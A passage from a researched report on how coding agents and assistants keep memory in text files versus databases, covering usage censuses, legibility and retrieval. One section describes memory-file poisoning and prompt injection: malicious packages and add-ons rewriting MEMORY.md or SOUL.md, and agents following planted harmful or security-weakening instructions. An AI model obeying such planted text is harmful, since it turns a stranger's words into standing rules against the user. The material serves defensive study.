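| `skills/<domain>/SKILL.md` | Rules and procedures for one area of work | How to install packages with pnpm |
| Raw archive | The original interactions | Priya's message |

The index links to procedures only indirectly, through the events that changed them. Qin and colleagues wanted this connection because a procedure often depends on the person. An assistant may remember that a user is vegetarian and how to order a team lunch, but still order the wrong food if nothing connects the two. In an audit of three memory systems, scattered or competing notes caused 59.8% of memory failures in early sessions and 72.9% in late ones. The rest came from evidence that was missing altogether.

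In PraxisMem, Qin and colleagues trained a small language model to manage memory files and rewarded it for location as well as content. A complete change in the right place earns one point, and the same change elsewhere earns 0.2. Suppose that a session calls for three changes and the model makes all three but puts one in the wrong file. It earns 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2 points. Dividing the points by the number of changes the model made gives precision, and dividing them by the number it should have made gives recall. Both are 2.2 / 3 = 0.73 here, so their combined score is also 0.73. This score makes up 80% of the reward. The rest depends on whether the model issues valid commands and avoids unnecessary steps and text.

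When rewarded only for content, the model scored 41.1% on a measure of how much of the required material it put in the right place. Adding the location reward raised the score to 47.2%, and extra guidance on errors the model kept missing raised it to 61.3%. Even after training for this specific layout, the model left out or misplaced a good deal of material.

### Common failures

The simplest failure is that the agent writes no notes. *Auto memory on 21 projects* (rulestack, September 2026) describes a Mac that had run Claude Code across a few dozen projects since the spring. Of its 21 memory folders, 17 were empty, and the other four contained two to four notes each. This is one person's machine, and an empty folder may be correct if nothing came up that the code didn't already show. But a user who assumes that Claude has been learning all along could easily be wrong. In some sessions Claude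 never writes notes, because auto memory is off by default in most self-hosted environments.

Claude Code gives every repository its own memory folder, so a lesson from one doesn't reach the others. A subagent with its own memory also has a separate folder. Three of the four folders with notes contained the same correction, which Claude had learned separately in each project. A user who notices the repetition can move the correction to the CLAUDE.md in their home folder, which loads in all projects. Sharing all notes between projects would create a different problem, because a note like "This project uses pnpm" is useless in a shared file unless it names the project.

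A wrong note can do more harm than a missing one. In *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), 13 copies of a Claude-based agent each spent 30 hours on a simulated island. The session restarted every hour, and only the agent's files carried over. One agent recorded that its "Place" command couldn't stack blocks reliably and that it should throw them instead. Placing did work, and the agent was among the weakest tower builders in its group until the researchers erased the belief from its files. Another agent recorded that a rock could not be placed, then happened to try again from higher up and succeeded. In another case, an agent credited a ring's long flight to its aerodynamic shape, but the simulation had no aerodynamics and the agent had compared measurements that weren't alike.

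Such notes are hard to correct because an agent that believes an action is impossible has little reason to try it again. As a precaution, Anthropic's routine for long software projects has the agent mark a feature as complete only after a full test confirms that it works. SOMEM's links would help an agent trace a belief to the events behind it, but its checks cover only whether a link works, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a note may still be wrong. Wording also matters. The island agent would have had a reason to try a different height if it had written "placing failed twice at this height" instead of "the rock can't be placed".

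## Who writes these files, and who else can change or read them?

Claude Code's notes stay on one machine, and Claude writes most of them. But programmers, their agents, setup commands and outside contributors can all write to an instruction file in a shared repository. Public repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing website, keep the history of these files, so researchers can count how many projects have them and how often the files change.

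### A census of popular projects

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 public repositories for an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the top folder. On 16 October 2026, Zarzycki used GitHub's search to find every repository that had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), had changed in the previous 90 days and was written mainly in one of thirteen programming languages. Archived projects and copies of other projects were left out. Many earlier studies started from projects already linked to agents, so they couldn't show how common the files are among popular projects.

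At least one of the two files appeared in 6,006 repositories, or 26.3%. The share rose from 23.2% of projects with fewer than 5,000 stars to 59.6% of the 89 projects with over 100,000. It also varied by language, from 13.0% for C to 40.8% for TypeScript. Another 646 repositories had only files in other formats, such as instructions for Copilot or Cursor.

Both files were present in 2,388 projects, but in 1,540 of these, CLAUDE.md only pointed to AGENTS.md, and in 182, AGENTS.md only pointed to CLAUDE.md. To avoid counting the same text twice, Zarzycki combined each project's files into one instruction set. The median set has 818 words, and the middle 80% of sets have between 163 and 3,010. Of the 5,942 sets with a usable history, 81.8% changed after creation.

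The census leaves out private repositories and files in subfolders, and it counts files that agents may never read. The histories cover only files that still existed in October 2026, and a renamed file looks new in them.

### AI-marked commits

Some coding agents sign the commits they make, for example with a last line that names Claude as co-author. Zarzycki calls a commit with such a signature AI-marked. Of the instruction sets, 17.7% began in an AI-marked commit and 41.7% had at least one. Of the 106,279 commits that changed the files, 24.5% were AI-marked.

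Claude's signature on a commit shows only that it had some part in the changes, which may include dozens of lines in several files. It doesn't show who wrote a given line. Suppose Priya types a new rule into the ferry site's CLAUDE.md and then asks Claude to commit the day's work. Claude signs the commit, even though Priya wrote the rule. The next day Claude drafts three rules in conversation, and Priya pastes them into the file and commits it by hand. That commit has no AI signature, although Claude wrote every new line.

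Whether an agent signs its commits depends on the tool and the project. Claude Code signs by default, but users can turn this off. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports instruction files that forbid ever adding signatures. In the census, 7.5% of the repositories with rules on commit messages prohibited crediting an AI, about twice as many as required it. More than 40% of the projects in which Robbes and colleagues found traces of agents had no traces in their commits. The marks also come mostly from Claude. Of the projects in the census with a recent AI-marked commit, 88.0% had one from Claude.

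The 24.5% is therefore a minimum for the share of commits made with an agent's help. The share of the text that agents wrote could be lower. Commits also don't show how closely a person supervised the agent or edited its draft. Claude Code's own notes lack even this evidence, because they are outside the repository and have no commits unless the user sets up a history for them.

### Frequent small edits

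Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, followed 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories, extending the group's earlier study of 253 CLAUDE.md files. They chose the repositories from a list of those to which agents had contributed. The share of files that changed in more than one commit was 67.0% for CLAUDE.md, 59.4% for AGENTS.md and 59.8% for Copilot's instruction files. The typical gap between commits was about a day for CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md and three days for Copilot's files.

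Two of the researchers read a random sample of 100 later commits, and a third settled their disagreements. Of these commits, 92 changed the instructions themselves, not just the formatting. Instructions were added in 66 commits and reworded in 32, but removed in at most 19, so the files tend to grow.

Commits that reworded an instruction came a median of 54.5 hours after the previous commit to the same file. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues conclude that developers correct the files as new needs come up rather than adjusting the wording by trial and error. This is plausible, but commits are poor evidence for it, since a developer can try several wordings and commit only the last.

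A larger collection also shows repeated editing. For *GHAgentFiles*, Cardoen, Mens and Decan searched 165,281 repositories that were at least a year old and had at least 300 commits. They found files for coding agents in 27,717 of them, with 142,294 file histories and 401,873 revisions up to 1 July 2026. Just over half of the histories, 72,100, belong to instruction files. The rest belong mainly to skills, which describe how to do one task. The instruction files have 239,240 revisions, an average of 3.3 per file including its creation. Edits outnumber new files, and people seldom delete or rename a file.

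About 15% of the repositories in Cardoen and colleagues' collection had an instruction file at the last count. That is a lower share than in Zarzycki's census, even though the count includes subfolders and more formats. But Cardoen and colleagues didn't require repositories to have 1,000 stars, and they collected their data three and a half months earlier.

To check the collection, all three researchers judged whether each of 666 files was meant for an agent. They never answered "no", but for 106 files all three answered "maybe", because those files might also serve another purpose, such as guiding human contributors.

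### Are the files hard to read?

People can only maintain these files if they understand them. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues measured readability with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is based on the length of sentences and words:

FRE = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A higher score means easier text, and plain English scores between 60 and 70. A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores 206.8 − 20.3 − 143.8 = 42.7. The median for CLAUDE.md files was close to that, at 42.4, which counts as difficult on this scale. The median was 44.4 for Copilot's files and 51.4 for AGENTS.md files.

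The formula doesn't suit these files well. One of the researchers rated 100 files as easy, normal or hard without seeing their scores, and the ratings correlated with the scores at only 0.19, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Files with easy scores were mostly lists of short commands. Files with hard scores often gave the fullest description of how the project was built, using technical terms that may give an experienced developer no trouble.

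Missing reasons may be a bigger obstacle than long sentences. In Zarzycki's census, 74.0% of the directives gave no reason. That figure is approximate, because language models sorted the statements and Zarzycki reviewed only 60 by hand. The ferry company's rule against editing the generated/ folder includes a reason ("a script rewrites them"). But a new programmer who reads the rule to ask before adding an outside library can't tell whether Priya was worried about security, cost or something else, because no reason is given.

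### Text from generators, frameworks and other projects

The most common outside source that Zarzycki could detect was the /init command, which generates a draft. Of the 5,998 instruction sets, 948 (15.8%) had a signature associated with /init. In 692 of them, the signature was the exact opening line that Claude Code's /init writes, and in 146 it was the set of headings that Codex's version produces. The true share could be higher, since people can delete the line and some tools leave no signature. People or agents later edited 82.4% of the sets with a signature, almost the same percentage as for sets without one.

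According to Anthropic, Claude Code's /init also reads a project's rules for Cursor and Copilot and includes the relevant parts in the new CLAUDE.md. If a CLAUDE.md already exists, /init suggests improvements instead of overwriting the file.

Some software adds its own text to instruction files. In the census, 93 sets (1.6%) contained a block written by a framework or development tool. The most common, in 44 sets, came from Next.js, a framework for building websites. Its development server inserts a note that the framework's functions may differ from those in the model's training data. If Priya built the ferry site with Next.js, starting the development server on a laptop could add this note to the project's instructions. The note may well be useful, but the framework's makers would be giving standing instructions to Priya's agent.

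Projects also share text. In 3.4% of the sets, Zarzycki found at least one paragraph that also appeared word for word in the files of two or more other owners. About half of these sets also had a generator's signature or a tool's block. The other 104 had neither, and 32 of those shared the same general guidelines for how coding agents should behave. Whole files were rarely near-copies of another owner's (1.0%). Altogether, 33.1% of the sets had some trace of outside text or began in an AI-marked commit.

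### When a stranger's text becomes an instruction

When an agent reads a web page, the text normally affects only that session. If part of the page is saved to a memory file, the agent reads it again in later sessions, next to the user's own rules and often with nothing to show where it came from. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents trust instructions in these files "as if the user authored them". That works as long as the user wrote or checked the text.

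A stranger's text can end up in these files in ordinary ways. A programmer may download a repository that already has an instruction file, accept an outside contributor's change to one, or paste in a setup that someone recommends online, adopting every instruction in it.

Gadgil and colleagues describe two cases of tampering. Cisco showed that a malicious software package could alter Claude Code's MEMORY.md files and affect every project on the machine. Anthropic blocked this method in version 2.1.50. The security company Snyk reported a real attack campaign, in which malicious add-ons from ClawHub, a public library for OpenClaw, changed users' SOUL.md and MEMORY.md files.

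It is less clear how easily outside text can get an agent to change its own memory. Gadgil and colleagues found this difficult, but they ran only a preliminary test. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports average attack success rates above 65% on both OpenClaw and Claude Code. In its tests, a defense written into the prompt helped before the text was saved but did little afterwards.

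Gadgil and colleagues' main experiment began with harmful instructions already in the files. They tested two models in Claude Code and two in Codex, with ten trials per condition. In single sessions, agents followed the instructions in 0% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and the type of harm. When the researchers planted two different instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 followed them least often, at 18.3% on average, but both remained in the files at the end of 93.3% of its runs. In one type of case, it warned the user about the suspicious text and offered to delete it. Asking first helps avoid deleting a user's real rules by mistake, but if the user doesn't respond, the text remains for the next session, which may use a weaker model. All four models now have successors, so the exact rates may be out of date.

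Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, tested newer models for a less visible kind of harm. Three agent setups, one with Claude Code and two with the open-source agent OpenCode, completed 36 programming tasks. Each setup did every task once without a memory file and once with each of two files that discouraged safety checks in the code. With a file, the share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points. In 204 comparisons of the same task with and without a file, only one of the two solutions was secure in 30 cases, and in 15 of those it was the one written with the file. With one run per condition, the study can't distinguish a small effect from chance, so it doesn't show that such files are harmless.

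Claude Code mentioned the memory file in about two thirds of its final messages to the developer, but OpenCode almost never did. OpenCode called the file an attack in its reasoning in 18 sessions, but mentioned the file in the final message in only four of them. Recognizing the attack didn't reliably protect the code. In three of the 18 sessions, the solution was insecure while the matching solution written without the file was secure. In two others, the solution written with the file was the secure one. A developer therefore can't judge whether the code is secure by whether the agent complains about its instructions.

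Bad instructions don't always come from an attacker. Through a deliberate search, *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) found that even harmless-looking edits to an assistant's files can lead to harmful actions.

### Review, approval and trust

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups defenses by whether they act before the agent stores a text, when it retrieves the text, or just before the text affects a decision.

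Before a change to a shared instruction file is stored, the main defense is review. Changes to AGENTS.md appear in diffs, and a project can require someone to approve them. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend reviewing memory files like code, making every change easy to see, and testing the agents' own code for security flaws. Agents' own notes are harder to review. Claude Code's notes are in a folder hidden in the user's home directory, and no diff appears when Claude changes one. Still, Gadgil and colleagues go too far in calling these notes "opaque to the user", since they are ordinary Markdown and the `/memory` command opens their folder.

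Claude Code also asks for approval before loading some imported files. Suppose a contributor adds a line to the ferry site's CLAUDE.md that imports a file from elsewhere on Priya's disk. The first time Claude Code finds such an import in a project, it lists the outside files and asks Priya to approve them. If she declines, the imports stay off and Claude Code doesn't ask again. Anthropic says the dialog is meant to protect users from files that other people commit to a shared project. Claude Code normally loads imports in the user's own ~/.claude/CLAUDE.md without asking, on the assumption that the user wrote them.

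The same approval covers links from a project's rules folder to files outside the project. Claude Code doesn't follow links to network locations, because looking up the address could contact someone else's server. But the approval dialog covers only files from outside the project, so a harmful line written directly in the project's CLAUDE.md doesn't trigger it.

A repository can also come with settings that change where Claude Code keeps its notes. Without a check, a stranger's project could supply its own notes or have the user's notes saved in an unexpected place, so Claude Code applies this setting only under the trust rule it uses for hooks. If the user blocks Claude from reading outside the working folder, Claude Code doesn't load notes from a folder the repository chose or save any there. Claude Code also ignores any setting in project files that controls whether Claude reads CLAUDE.md,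 AGENTS.md or both.

Permission rules and hooks can block an action just before the agent takes it, whatever the memory files contain. If Priya's settings deny access to the payment keys, no line in CLAUDE.md can restore it. But someone has to think of the dangerous action in advance, and a permission rule won't catch code that is slightly less secure than it should be.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a stricter design in which memories from untrusted sources stay separate until the agent's software approves them. Trusted memory that loads automatically may hold only structured entries with little authority. This would make it harder for a stranger's sentence to become a rule, but the agent would lose some of the freedom that makes plain-text notes useful, a tradeoff the paper accepts.

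### Who else can read the notes

Any program running under the user's account can usually open these files unless the user restricts access. In February 2026, the security firm Hudson Rock reported that malware had copied an OpenClaw user's soul.md and memory files. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim’s Digital Life*, the malware searched for sensitive file types and for certain folder names, such as .openclaw. It may have been looking for ordinary passwords and keys, and copied the assistant's files along with them.

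Hudson Rock inferred from the instructions in soul.md that the memory files probably contained daily logs, private messages and calendar entries. Its report is therefore firm evidence of the theft but weaker evidence of the files' contents. The malware also took cryptographic keys and an access token. According to The Hacker News (2026), an attacker with the token could connect to the user's assistant if it was reachable from outside, or pose as the user's software. The user can replace keys and tokens but can't make copied personal notes private again.

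People can also share private notes by mistake. CLAUDE.local.md is meant for personal instructions, but Git doesn't exclude it by default. Anthropic tells users to add it to .gitignore, a list of files that Git should leave out, and Claude Code's interactive version of /init adds the entry when the user chooses personal instructions. If the entry is missing and someone commits everything in the folder, the notes become part of the shared history, and deleting the file later doesn't remove them from earlier commits. Cardoen and colleagues included CLAUDE.local.md in their search, so researchers could use their data to count how many projects have committed one.

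Robbes and colleagues estimate that 20% of projects with agent files use .gitignore to keep all of them out of the repository. This prevents accidental publication, but teammates don't get the instructions and can't review them.

The company that runs the model also receives everything loaded into the context window, including notes kept out of Git, unless the model runs on the user's own machine.

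### Are databases safer?

Attackers can tamper with databases too. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* cites two attacks on agents' stored memories, AgentPoison and MINJA. MINJA works through ordinary queries to the agent, without direct access to the store. A vector database also has no built-in way to check whether a source is trustworthy. As *The Price of Safety* explains, retrieval ranks memories by similarity, so a convincing planted record can rank as high as a real one. Such a record affects only the sessions that retrieve it, while a planted line in an always-loaded file reaches every session. But anyone who opens a shared file can see the planted line.

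A database can protect privacy by requiring a login, giving people different rights and recording who read what, whereas a folder of text files on a laptop usually relies on the computer's own permissions. But the agent needs credentials to log in, and malware that steals them may be able to read the database. Malware can also copy a small database stored as a file on the same laptop, and a single breach of a central database may expose many users' memories. Text files can have stronger controls too, such as the read-only folders and saved versions in Claude Managed Agents. For one person's notes on one computer, a database adds little protection unless it is encrypted and its key is stored elsewhere. A company whose agents serve many customers benefits more from a database, because it must keep each customer's memories private from the others.

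## What can a person learn from a file that a database would hide?

People who keep an agent's memory in text files usually say they do so because they can read it. Even Mem0's *Your AI Agent's Memory Is Just a File?* (2026), a long case against memory files from a company that sells a memory database, concedes that a developer can print the file and see every fact in plain text. It adds, "Try doing that with a vector database."

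A database doesn't necessarily hide what a file shows, since most vector databases store readable sentences next to their embeddings. And a person who has read every memory file may still not know why the agent acted as it did.

### Five tests

Being able to read a memory involves several abilities, and a system can offer some without the others. A memory is legible to the extent that a person can:

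1. open it
2. understand it
3. see all of it
4. tell which parts the model used
5. change it with a predictable result

The table applies these tests to plain files and three alternatives. A graph database stores facts as links between things. With hosted memory, the provider of an assistant such as ChatGPT stores the memory on its own servers.

| Test | Plain files | Vector database | Graph database | Hosted memory |
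|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | In any text editor | With a database tool or the app's own screen | With a database tool or the app's own screen | Only on the provider's screens |
| Understand | Yes, if the notes are clear | The text, but not the embeddings | Single links, but a large graph is hard to follow | Usually, since it is ordinary prose |
| See all | Yes, for the files themselves | Yes, with full access | Yes, with full access | Every topic in Claude, a summary in ChatGPT |
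| Tell what the model used | Which files loaded, but not which lines mattered | Which records it received, if the system logs them | Which passages it received, if the system logs them | In part |
| Change | The text, reliably | Only if the embedding changes too | Only if linked facts and source passages change too | Depends on where else the fact is stored |

### What a vector database stores

RedNote, a social network with 400 million users, keeps about 3.6 billion memories about them for question answering, recommendations and search. *RedMem-Store* (Tian, Ma et al., 2026) describes each memory as a short record containing text, an embedding, and metadata such as the date and whether it is a preference, a fact or an event. An engineer with access could read the text as easily as a line in MEMORY.md. There is often little to read, since 73% of users have ten memories or fewer.

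Whether RedNote's users can read their own records depends on what the app displays, not on how the records are stored. Conversely, the text files that a model sees through Anthropic's memory tool may actually be database records.

The ranking that selects records for the model is much harder to read than the records. For each request, RedNote's store compares the embedding of the query with the embeddings of that user's memories, each of which has 1,024 numbers. It also scores the memories by keyword. It then combines a memory's places in the two rankings:

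score = 1 / (k + rank by similarity) + 1 / (k + rank by keywords)

The system fetches and passes on the text of only the highest-scoring memories, 20 of them in Tian and colleagues' tests. Suppose the constant k is 60, a common choice. A memory that comes first by similarity and third by keywords scores 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.03227. One that comes second in both scores 2/62 = 0.03226 and ranks just below it. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but nobody can explain from looking at 1,024 numbers why one memory came first by similarity and the other second.

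Ranking does give databases an advantage when a developer is investigating a wrong answer. If a store sends the model 20 memories and logs them, the developer has 20 sentences to check. When Claude Code loads a 200-line CLAUDE.md, any of the 200 lines could be responsible. Neither a log nor a file shows which sentence influenced the answer. To find out, someone has to change a sentence and compare the results.

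### Correcting "uses npm"

Suppose that Priya's ferry site still uses npm, and that its memory contains this fact in two forms. One is a line in an always-loaded file:

```
- Harbour uses npm.
```

The other is a record in a vector database:

```
id: 17
text: Harbour uses npm.
embedding: [0.80, 0.60]
type: project fact
```

The embedding here has only two numbers, which are invented, to keep the calculation short.

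When the project moves to pnpm, Priya changes "npm" to "pnpm" in the file, and the next session starts with the corrected text. She makes the same change to the text of record 17, and the database viewer now displays "Harbour uses pnpm." But the program searches by embedding, and the record's embedding still represents the old sentence.

Priya then asks, "How do I set up pnpm on the new server?" The embedding of this question is [0.28, 0.96]. To compare two embeddings of length 1, the program multiplies their matching numbers and adds the results. For record 17 with its old embedding, that gives 0.28 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.60 = 0.80. Here is how it compares with another record:

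| Record | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| 17, "Harbour uses pnpm," with its old embedding | [0.80, 0.60] | 0.80 |
| 17, "Harbour uses pnpm," with a new embedding | [0.60, 0.80] | 0.94 |
| 23, "The new server runs Linux" | [0.69, 0.72] | 0.88 |

If the program passes on only the best match, the model receives the sentence about Linux instead of the one about pnpm because of the old embedding. With a new embedding, record 17 would be the best match. Priya would have trouble finding the fault because all the text she can read is correct.

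The example exaggerates the danger of this edit. Real programs usually return several records, and sentences about npm and pnpm probably have similar embeddings, so record 17 would often reach the model anyway. A keyword search like RedNote's could also find the word "pnpm" if its index was up to date. The damage is greater when the new text is about a different subject. If Priya had changed record 17 to "The spring timetable goes live on 1 April," the program would return it for questions about packages and might miss it when someone asked about the timetable.

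Software can prevent the problem by computing a new embedding whenever the text changes. RedNote's store replaces the whole memory with each update, so it has no step that changes only the text. The risk is higher when someone edits the text outside the software, as can happen with text files that have a search index. Mem0 warns developers who add such an index that they must re-embed every edited memory and remove the embedding of every deleted one.

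A correction can also leave the old fact in place. Mem0's current product adds the new fact next to it and relies on ranking by recency and relevance to put the current one first. This preserves history, which can be useful, but anyone reading the store will find both "uses npm" and "uses pnpm" and must understand the ranking to predict which one the model will get.

### What a graph adds

A graph database would store the same fact as the link Harbour → uses → npm, which a person can read as easily as the sentence. A person can also query the graph to find which of Priya's projects use npm, which would otherwise require reading every file. Du gives the example of finding all failures that involved a certain service in the last seven days. For questions like these, a person can learn more from a database than from a folder of notes, although someone has to decide in advance how to structure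 the data.

Retrieval from a graph can be as hard to follow as retrieval by embedding. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agent memory, includes a graph-based system called HippoRAG 2. HippoRAG 2 extracts links from text, finds those relevant to a query and spreads scores from them through the graph. The model then receives the original passages with the highest scores. If a person corrected only the link from Harbour to npm, the old passage would stay the same, and the model could still receive it.

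Paterson's *Agent memory as a file format* objects to graphs for a different reason, arguing that they take information out of its context and leave isolated facts that make little sense to the agent or its user. "Harbour uses npm" has this fault because it gives no reason or date, but it would have the same fault in a text file. A fuller note helps, such as Claude's record that an install had once changed the lock file and broken a release.

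### Memory in ChatGPT and Claude

According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list that users could read item by item. The list depended on strong cues such as "remember", and its entries went stale. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats, and in June 2026 it began to roll out a new system built on that process. The new system can revise a memory such as "You're going to Singapore in July" once the trip is over. Users now review a summary of what the system has put together.

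The summary is easy to read, but OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes it as a high-level view that may omit details. A Sources list can appear below a response, showing which chats, memories or files contributed to it, though it "may not show every factor". The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring up a subject less often but does not delete the information. To remove a saved fact, the user has to delete both the memory and the chat where it first came up, then check the summary, other chats, files and connected apps. Users can go back to the older list where that option is available.

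Anthropic has moved in the other direction with its Claude chat app. On 25 August 2026, it announced that users could see everything Claude remembers "topic by topic" and edit or delete any of it (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?*, Claude saves these topics as the user chats, so a new deadline is available in the next conversation. Each project has a separate memory, so a user with several projects has several places to check. Because Claude can also search past chats, a fact that the user deletes from a topic may still turn up in an old conversation.

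### Asking the agent

Users can also ask an assistant what it remembers, which OpenAI suggests for anyone who wants more detail than the summary gives. To test how well this works, Goel and colleagues loaded past conversations into five memory systems and had the agent report what its memory contained on a given topic. Another model graded whether the answer was complete, gave the origin of each fact, distinguished current facts from old ones, and left out anything invented or unrelated.

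Across 320 scenarios, average scores ranged from 65.9% to 84.0%. The highest score went to a simple baseline that put stored text directly into the context window, up to a fixed limit. An always-loaded memory file works similarly, so a user can find out what is in the file more reliably by opening it than by asking the agent. The scores don't distinguish between facts that never reached the agent and facts it failed to report.

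The systems did much worse on requests to change memory. The best system carried out 47% of deletion requests, and none carried out more than 3.7% of edits. The edit test was strict because the agent also had to update any fact that depended on the changed one and stop mentioning the old version. Goel and colleagues also connected each system through a common interface that left out some features, such as Mem0's command for deleting a record by its identifier. Mem0's score of zero for deletions therefore doesn't show what a developer can do with the product. They didn't test a folder of text files. They recommend screens where people can view and correct memories themselves.

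### Do people look?

ChatGPT created most of its saved memories without the user asking, which is a good reason to check them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) examined 2,050 entries from 80 users and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them unprompted. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found no phrase such as "remember this" in the messages just before over 95% of memory updates. Its data, collected in February 2026 before the change to summaries, came from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

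People may not find a memory screen even when an assistant has one. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to discuss a fictional problem with an assistant that had a memory screen, and to assume they didn't want it to keep what they had said. Only three found the screen without help. Seven asked the assistant to forget, which worked poorly in Goel and colleagues' tests, and two deleted the conversation. This was a small study of a prototype, but all 15 people used AI at least weekly and had previously wanted an assistant to forget something, so they had more reason than most to look for the controls.

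In a survey for the same paper, 146 people described 179 times they had wanted an assistant to forget something. Some couldn't find the right entry in a long list, and others deleted it but doubted it was gone. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports similar confusion from interviews with 18 people in China. Some believed an assistant's memory lasted only for one conversation, and one wasn't sure it had a memory at all. The participants still wanted to be able to review, edit and delete what it stored.

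No study appears to have measured how often people open a coding agent's notes or correct them. Commit histories can't be used to measure this, because they normally leave out Claude Code's own notes and never show who has read a file. Programmers may check their agents' notes more often than chat app users do, because they already spend the day in a text editor, but this is only a guess.

### What files leave hidden

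Even if Priya read every memory file on her laptop, she couldn't explain all of the agent's behavior, because much of it comes from the model's weights. If the agent indents code by two spaces and no file mentions indentation, the habit may come from training or from the surrounding code. Priya can add a line asking for different indentation, but there is no existing line to correct. The agent may also be acting on a remark from an hour ago that is in its context window but not in any memory file.

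The files can also contain more than the agent has read. If Claude never opens the note about installing packages, Priya can learn from that note only what Claude could have known. She would have to check which files Claude opened in that session.

Products may keep other stores besides memory files, such as Codex's local database of possible memories. Coding agents also save transcripts of their sessions, in formats that vary by tool. A transcript may record failed attempts that nobody put in the notes. Even a plain-text transcript can be hard to read, with a few sentences of conversation scattered among hundreds of commands and their output. Software can convert the transcripts to one format and present them as a read-only folder, which an agent can search with its usual file tools.

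Some plain-text notes are too short to be useful to a person, and some files are too long. A new colleague who reads "No widget" can't tell that Priya turned down a calendar widget because it was slow on old phones. In a file of 5,000 lines, Priya could understand any line she read, yet miss that two facts hundreds of lines apart contradict each other.

### The dispute over search

Some of the strongest supporters of files also accept databases. In Paterson's memoryfield format, the agent writes its memories as Markdown pages of up to about 1,300 words. With an optional index in SQLite, a database that fits in one file, the agent can search for pages by meaning and then read the matches in full. This takes at most two steps, while following links from page to page can take many more. The agent can also use any tool that works on text, and one agent has put small data tables inside its notes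 and queried them.

A similarity search returns the closest pages even if none is very close, and an outdated page about npm may be as close to a question about packages as the current one. Paterson's claim that irrelevant memories do no harm in this system because the search never returns them is therefore too strong.

Laravel, which makes a framework for building websites, described its work on Boost, an add-on that supplies project conventions to coding agents, in *Semantic memory or just Markdown?* (September 2026). The developer built a tool that stored conventions and used embeddings to search them by meaning, then deleted it after five days. A mature project might have a few dozen short files of conventions, which an agent can list and search by keyword. An index would have added work and could have stopped matching the correct text.

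But the agents, especially the smaller models, often ignored the plain folder of rules that replaced it. They had to decide whether any rule was relevant before seeing what the folder contained. Laravel then generated a table matching file paths to rule files and included it in the starting instructions. Laravel says the agents followed the rules more consistently after that, but gives no figures.

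Mem0 lists seven weaknesses of files: they fill the context window, can't be searched by meaning, don't record when a fact stopped being true, lose changes when several programs write at once, leave contradictions in place, don't separate users, and never discard old information. Some of these affect people as much as agents. If a note mentions a move from React to Svelte, two tools for building web pages, a keyword search for "frontend framework" won't find it. A database that searches by meaning probably would, which makes the note easier to find there than in a file.

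Other items on the list depend on how people set up the files. Mem0 assumes that an agent loads all its memories at once, which isn't true of Claude Code's notes. Lines in a text file aren't dated automatically, but a writer can add dates, and Git can show when each line in a shared file last changed.

Mem0 and Laravel disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Mem0 considers files adequate for up to about 200 memories that rarely change, with one user and one program writing at a time, and Laravel's few dozen files are well within that limit. For larger collections, Paterson's arrangement keeps the pages as the original and treats the index as "a deletable cache". If an embedding no longer matches its text, as in the npm example, the user can delete the index and rebuild it from the pages.

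## Do agents remember as well with files as with databases?

Current evidence suggests that an agent can remember about as well with files as with a database, and that the model and its search tools often matter more than the storage. Similarity search over the original text is hard to beat for accuracy, while organizing files into folders mainly reduces how much the agent has to read. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which an agent answers questions about old conversations, and some of the systems classed as "files" in these tests also use embeddings.

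### Two ways to find a memory

An agent with a folder of notes searches it much as a programmer would, by listing the folder and opening a file with a promising name, or by searching all the files for a word. Suppose Priya asks why a customer of the ferry site saw the error PAY-407. The agent searches the notes for "PAY-407", gets the name of one file and reads it. With a vector database, the model would instead get the passages closest in meaning to her question in a single step.

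Word search should work better when the question contains an exact name, code or command, because the embeddings of codes like PAY-407 and PAY-408 may be almost the same. It also finds a note the agent has just saved, without waiting for an index to update. Similarity search should work better when the question and the note use different words. Browsing suits questions about a whole subject, since related notes are stored together, but it depends on good file names.

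Browsing also takes more steps, and each step is another call to the model, which has to process the earlier text again. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that listing and searching files took up about 43% of agents' turns and 28% of their costs, averaged over several benchmarks. In a test of different layouts with Claude Code and Codex, agents made 3 to 6 searches per run when all the files were in one folder with descriptive names, and 7 to 16 when the files were in nested folders with long random identifiers as names.

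Someone has to build an index and keep it current, as *memory for coding agents* points out, whereas a folder needs no upkeep until an agent reads it. Searching a folder is also what coding agents have had the most training in. *Magnolia* (2026), an agent for computational chemistry, starts without similarity search, which its designers plan to add only when keyword search becomes the limiting factor. It ranks Markdown notes by details such as title, tags, age and whether recent runs succeeded, and can ask a model to reorder the top candidates.

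### Letta's test of August 2025

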